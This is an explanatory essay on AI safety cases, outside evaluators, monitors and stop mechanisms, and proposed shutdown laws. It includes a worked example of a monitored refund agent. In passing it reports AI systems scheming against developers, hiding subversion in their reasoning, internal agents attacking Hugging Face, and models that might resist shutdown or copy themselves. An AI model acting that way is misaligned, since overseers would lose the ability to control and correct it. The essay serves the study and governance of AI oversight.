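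ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo will test: training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The fourth claim supports the second and third, because a record with no attempts is weak evidence that there were none if a model can subvert its safeguards without showing it.

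Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### How Anthropic's approach differs

Anthropic has used a similar idea for longer. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which called for an "affirmative case" that the company had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk decisions went to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The policy in force since February 2026 relies instead on published risk reports on the company's models. Anthropic had also promised to pause whenever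 safeguards were inadequate, but the new policy drops that promise for cases where pausing would mean falling behind a competitor.

Anthropic has voluntarily slowed down. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, it delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It also now waits 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.

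OpenAI's system is more closely tied to individual jobs, so a missing safety case can prevent a job from starting. Anthropic's reports cover risk more broadly, but a report by itself doesn't stop anything. At both companies, the people who judge whether a safety case is adequate mostly work for the company or sit on its governing bodies.

### What critics say the cases lack

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers normally start a safety case when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until they scrap it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name but not enough of the method. The AI safety cases they reviewed mostly concern the moment of release, and amount to an argument that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is considered safe because of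 decisions made throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the argument.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers often skip steps that should come before the safety argument. Engineers first list the hazards and estimate how likely and severe each one is. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains. For AI, there is no agreed list of hazards. One influential proposal counts only disasters that kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage gets that large.

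OpenAI and Apollo reported that a training method reduced scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions) from over 10% to under 1% in tests. That is a large improvement, but a conventional safety case would also have to record who accepts the remaining risk and why reducing it further isn't practicable.

OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this criticism, since they apply before training and make particular managers responsible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that Feakins and colleagues discuss, had also proposed cases for both developing and deploying systems. But Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting the argument into separate cases for each stage, and writing a case for each training run or research job could do that. A reviewer who sees only the case for release might not learn that graders had accidentally seen the model's reasoning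 months earlier, an accident that would make the monitor less trustworthy.

Their example shows how to arrange claims and evidence about two hazards, but it contains no failure rates, and they expect many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere to work poorly for AI. The method should help developers find gaps, but it doesn't measure how large those gaps are.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He argues that writing a case for a fixed conclusion encourages bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree this is a danger and call the result "paper safety". They think the remedy is to collect evidence about risks throughout development and build the case from that. The Nimrod review suggests that established industries haven't always managed this either.

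In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component that safety depends on, and that this isn't feasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, ideally conventional ones that engineers can fully analyse.

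Control Room follows this advice only in part. The software that refuses requests is conventional, but the monitors that trigger it are mostly AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need AI, because a car can't avoid other vehicles without recognising them. Similarly, no conventional program can reliably tell a helpful email from a manipulative one, but it can limit how many emails an agent sends and to whom.

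### A model argument for one agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to settle refund requests overnight. The agent can approve ten refunds a minute, at up to £100 each. It needs a valid permit for every action. If a monitor or a member of staff revokes the permit, a conventional program refuses the action.

The shop has verified this stop for one agent running one version of the model, inside the shop's own systems, in sessions of up to two hours. Engineers ran 299 automated drills on a copy of those systems, crashing the permit program in some of them. The agent stopped within 30 seconds every time, which gives 95% confidence that the stop fails less than 1% of the time under these conditions. They also planted 59 incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen. The monitor caught all of them within half an hour, which gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of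 such incidents. Adding the two limits puts the chance that the monitor misses an incident or the stop fails below 6%, with at least 90% confidence.

The shop then assumes that the agent misbehaves once a month, that one incident in ten falls outside the verified set, and that the stop always fails in those cases. The residual failure rate is 12 × (0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 1), or about 1.8 unstopped incidents a year. An agent that approved improper refunds for a whole session could cost the shop £120,000. At that cost per incident, the expected loss is about £220,000 a year.

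That is too much, and better drills would hardly help. Instead, the shop asks its payment provider to block refunds beyond £5,000 a night. Staff check the list every morning, so an incident lasts one night at most, and the expected loss falls to about £9,000 a year. Even if half of all incidents fell outside the verified set, the expected loss would be only about £32,000. The decision therefore doesn't depend much on the coverage figure, which is largely a guess. The limit also works even if nobody knows what the agent intends.

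It doesn't protect customers' data, however, and the shop has several other gaps to deal with.

| Known gap | Restriction | Finding that withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested sessions longer than two hours | Access keys expire after two hours | A key still works after the session |
| The shop can't recall a completed refund | The payment provider enforces the nightly limit | Refunds exceed the limit |
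| The shop can't recover leaked data | The agent sees order numbers and amounts, but no addresses, and has no internet access | The agent reaches other data or another network |
| The monitor may miss unfamiliar misbehaviour | Staff check the refunds every morning | The monitor misses a planted incident, or staff find a real one that it missed |
| A new model may reveal less in its reasoning | The shop keeps the same model version | Someone changes the model without repeating the tests |

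Every week, staff revoke the permit at a random time during a live session, so a fault in the stop mechanism stays hidden for half a week on average. Every month, somebody plants an incident without warning the person on call, and at least one of these drills each quarter is on a weekend. If the person on call doesn't respond within 30 minutes, the agent stays off until the shop has fixed the cause.

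Permission would also end after four or more real incidents in one month. At the assumed rate of one a month, that would happen in only about 2% of months, so the assumed rate would probably be too low. After any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, the shop repeats both sets of tests. It has to write new test incidents for the monitor, because the monitor's developers have seen the old ones.

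### Rules in Europe

The shop would have written this case voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires parts of such a case, but only for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or helping to run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust.

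The provider must test the system before selling it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Outside bodies must check some biometric systems, as well as AI in certain products that already need an independent assessment, such as many medical devices. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

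Neither article was written for an experiment inside an AI company. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with those rules and with California's existing law. The framework covers OpenAI's released models, and covers internal ones "in some cases" for risks from circumventing oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, so the scope of such rules matters as much as their requirements.

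### Proposals in the United States

In November 2026, a panel of four experts recommended new laws to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Under the proposals, CalMatters reports, developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order an immediate shutdown. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days.

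Independent auditors would test the models, and the state could revoke their licences if they weren't independent or competent enough. The panel also suggests that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. A METR staff member had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

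Congress is considering several proposals, including an AI Kill Switch Act, but federal law still has no general requirement for a working shutdown. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. The tests would cover loss of control, and a developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

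*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another federal proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for compulsory testing by the government or third parties, and for the authorities to have the power to block a model. His proposal would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, so it would cover experiments like the one in July.

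Others prefer to agree on good practice first. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, and that shared practice could later inform formal standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Developers can update such standards quickly but can also ignore them.

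### Should a shutdown capability be compulsory?

A developer that stops a model pays the full cost of stopping but would bear only part of the harm the model could cause if it kept running. Suppose a pause costs a company £50 million and avoids an expected £80 million of damage, of which the company would pay £20 million. Society gains from the pause, but the company loses £30 million. Competition makes pausing even less attractive. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, OpenAI has said that it paused despite the harm to its competitive position, without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. It wants common standards so that more careful companies aren't at a disadvantage.

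Compulsory demonstrations would also reveal ordinary faults before an emergency does. One realistic drill might well have shown OpenAI that its staff didn't know whether the monitor was supposed to stop a run by itself. This argument holds whether or not AI systems will resist shutdown, and a drill is cheap compared with a frontier training run.

The main practical objection to letting officials order shutdowns is disruption. Suppose that taking a widely used model offline costs its customers £10 million a day, and that once every 20 years a shutdown prevents £200 million of damage, an average benefit of £10 million a year. If officials also order two mistaken one-day shutdowns a year, those cost £20 million, and the power does more harm than good. If officials could stop only the affected customer or job, at 1% of the cost, the mistakes would cost £200,000 a year. So the law should require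 developers to be able to stop a single customer or job as well as the whole model, and officials should normally start with the narrowest measure that would work.

People could also misuse the switch. An official who can shut down a company's main product could threaten to do so in a dispute unrelated to safety. A hacker who gained control of the switch could cut off every customer at once. If the system is fail-closed, the hacker only has to disable the authorisation service. That may be a reasonable risk for OpenAI's research, but not for a model that a hospital relies on. Requiring two organisations to confirm a shutdown order would help, as would a rapid court review afterwards, but there may not be time to wait for the second confirmation.

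False reassurance is harder to prevent. A developer could pass a shutdown demonstration by stopping a cooperative model on a date set in advance. That would be little evidence that it could stop a model that resists, has copied itself elsewhere, or is available for anyone to download. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. Requiring demonstrations could increase the risk if lawmakers took a successful one as a reason to allow a model they would otherwise have refused.

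This means a demonstration should not be treated as proof of safety, but it is a weak argument against requiring one. An auditor could make the test more informative by choosing when it happens, planting misbehaviour instead of asking staff to press a button, and timing the whole response. The risks of disruption and misuse count mostly against letting officials order a shutdown, and much less against requiring developers to show that they can stop their own systems. The case for giving officials that power is strongest when a company can stop a dangerous system but refuses to, which is the situation the California panel had in mind.
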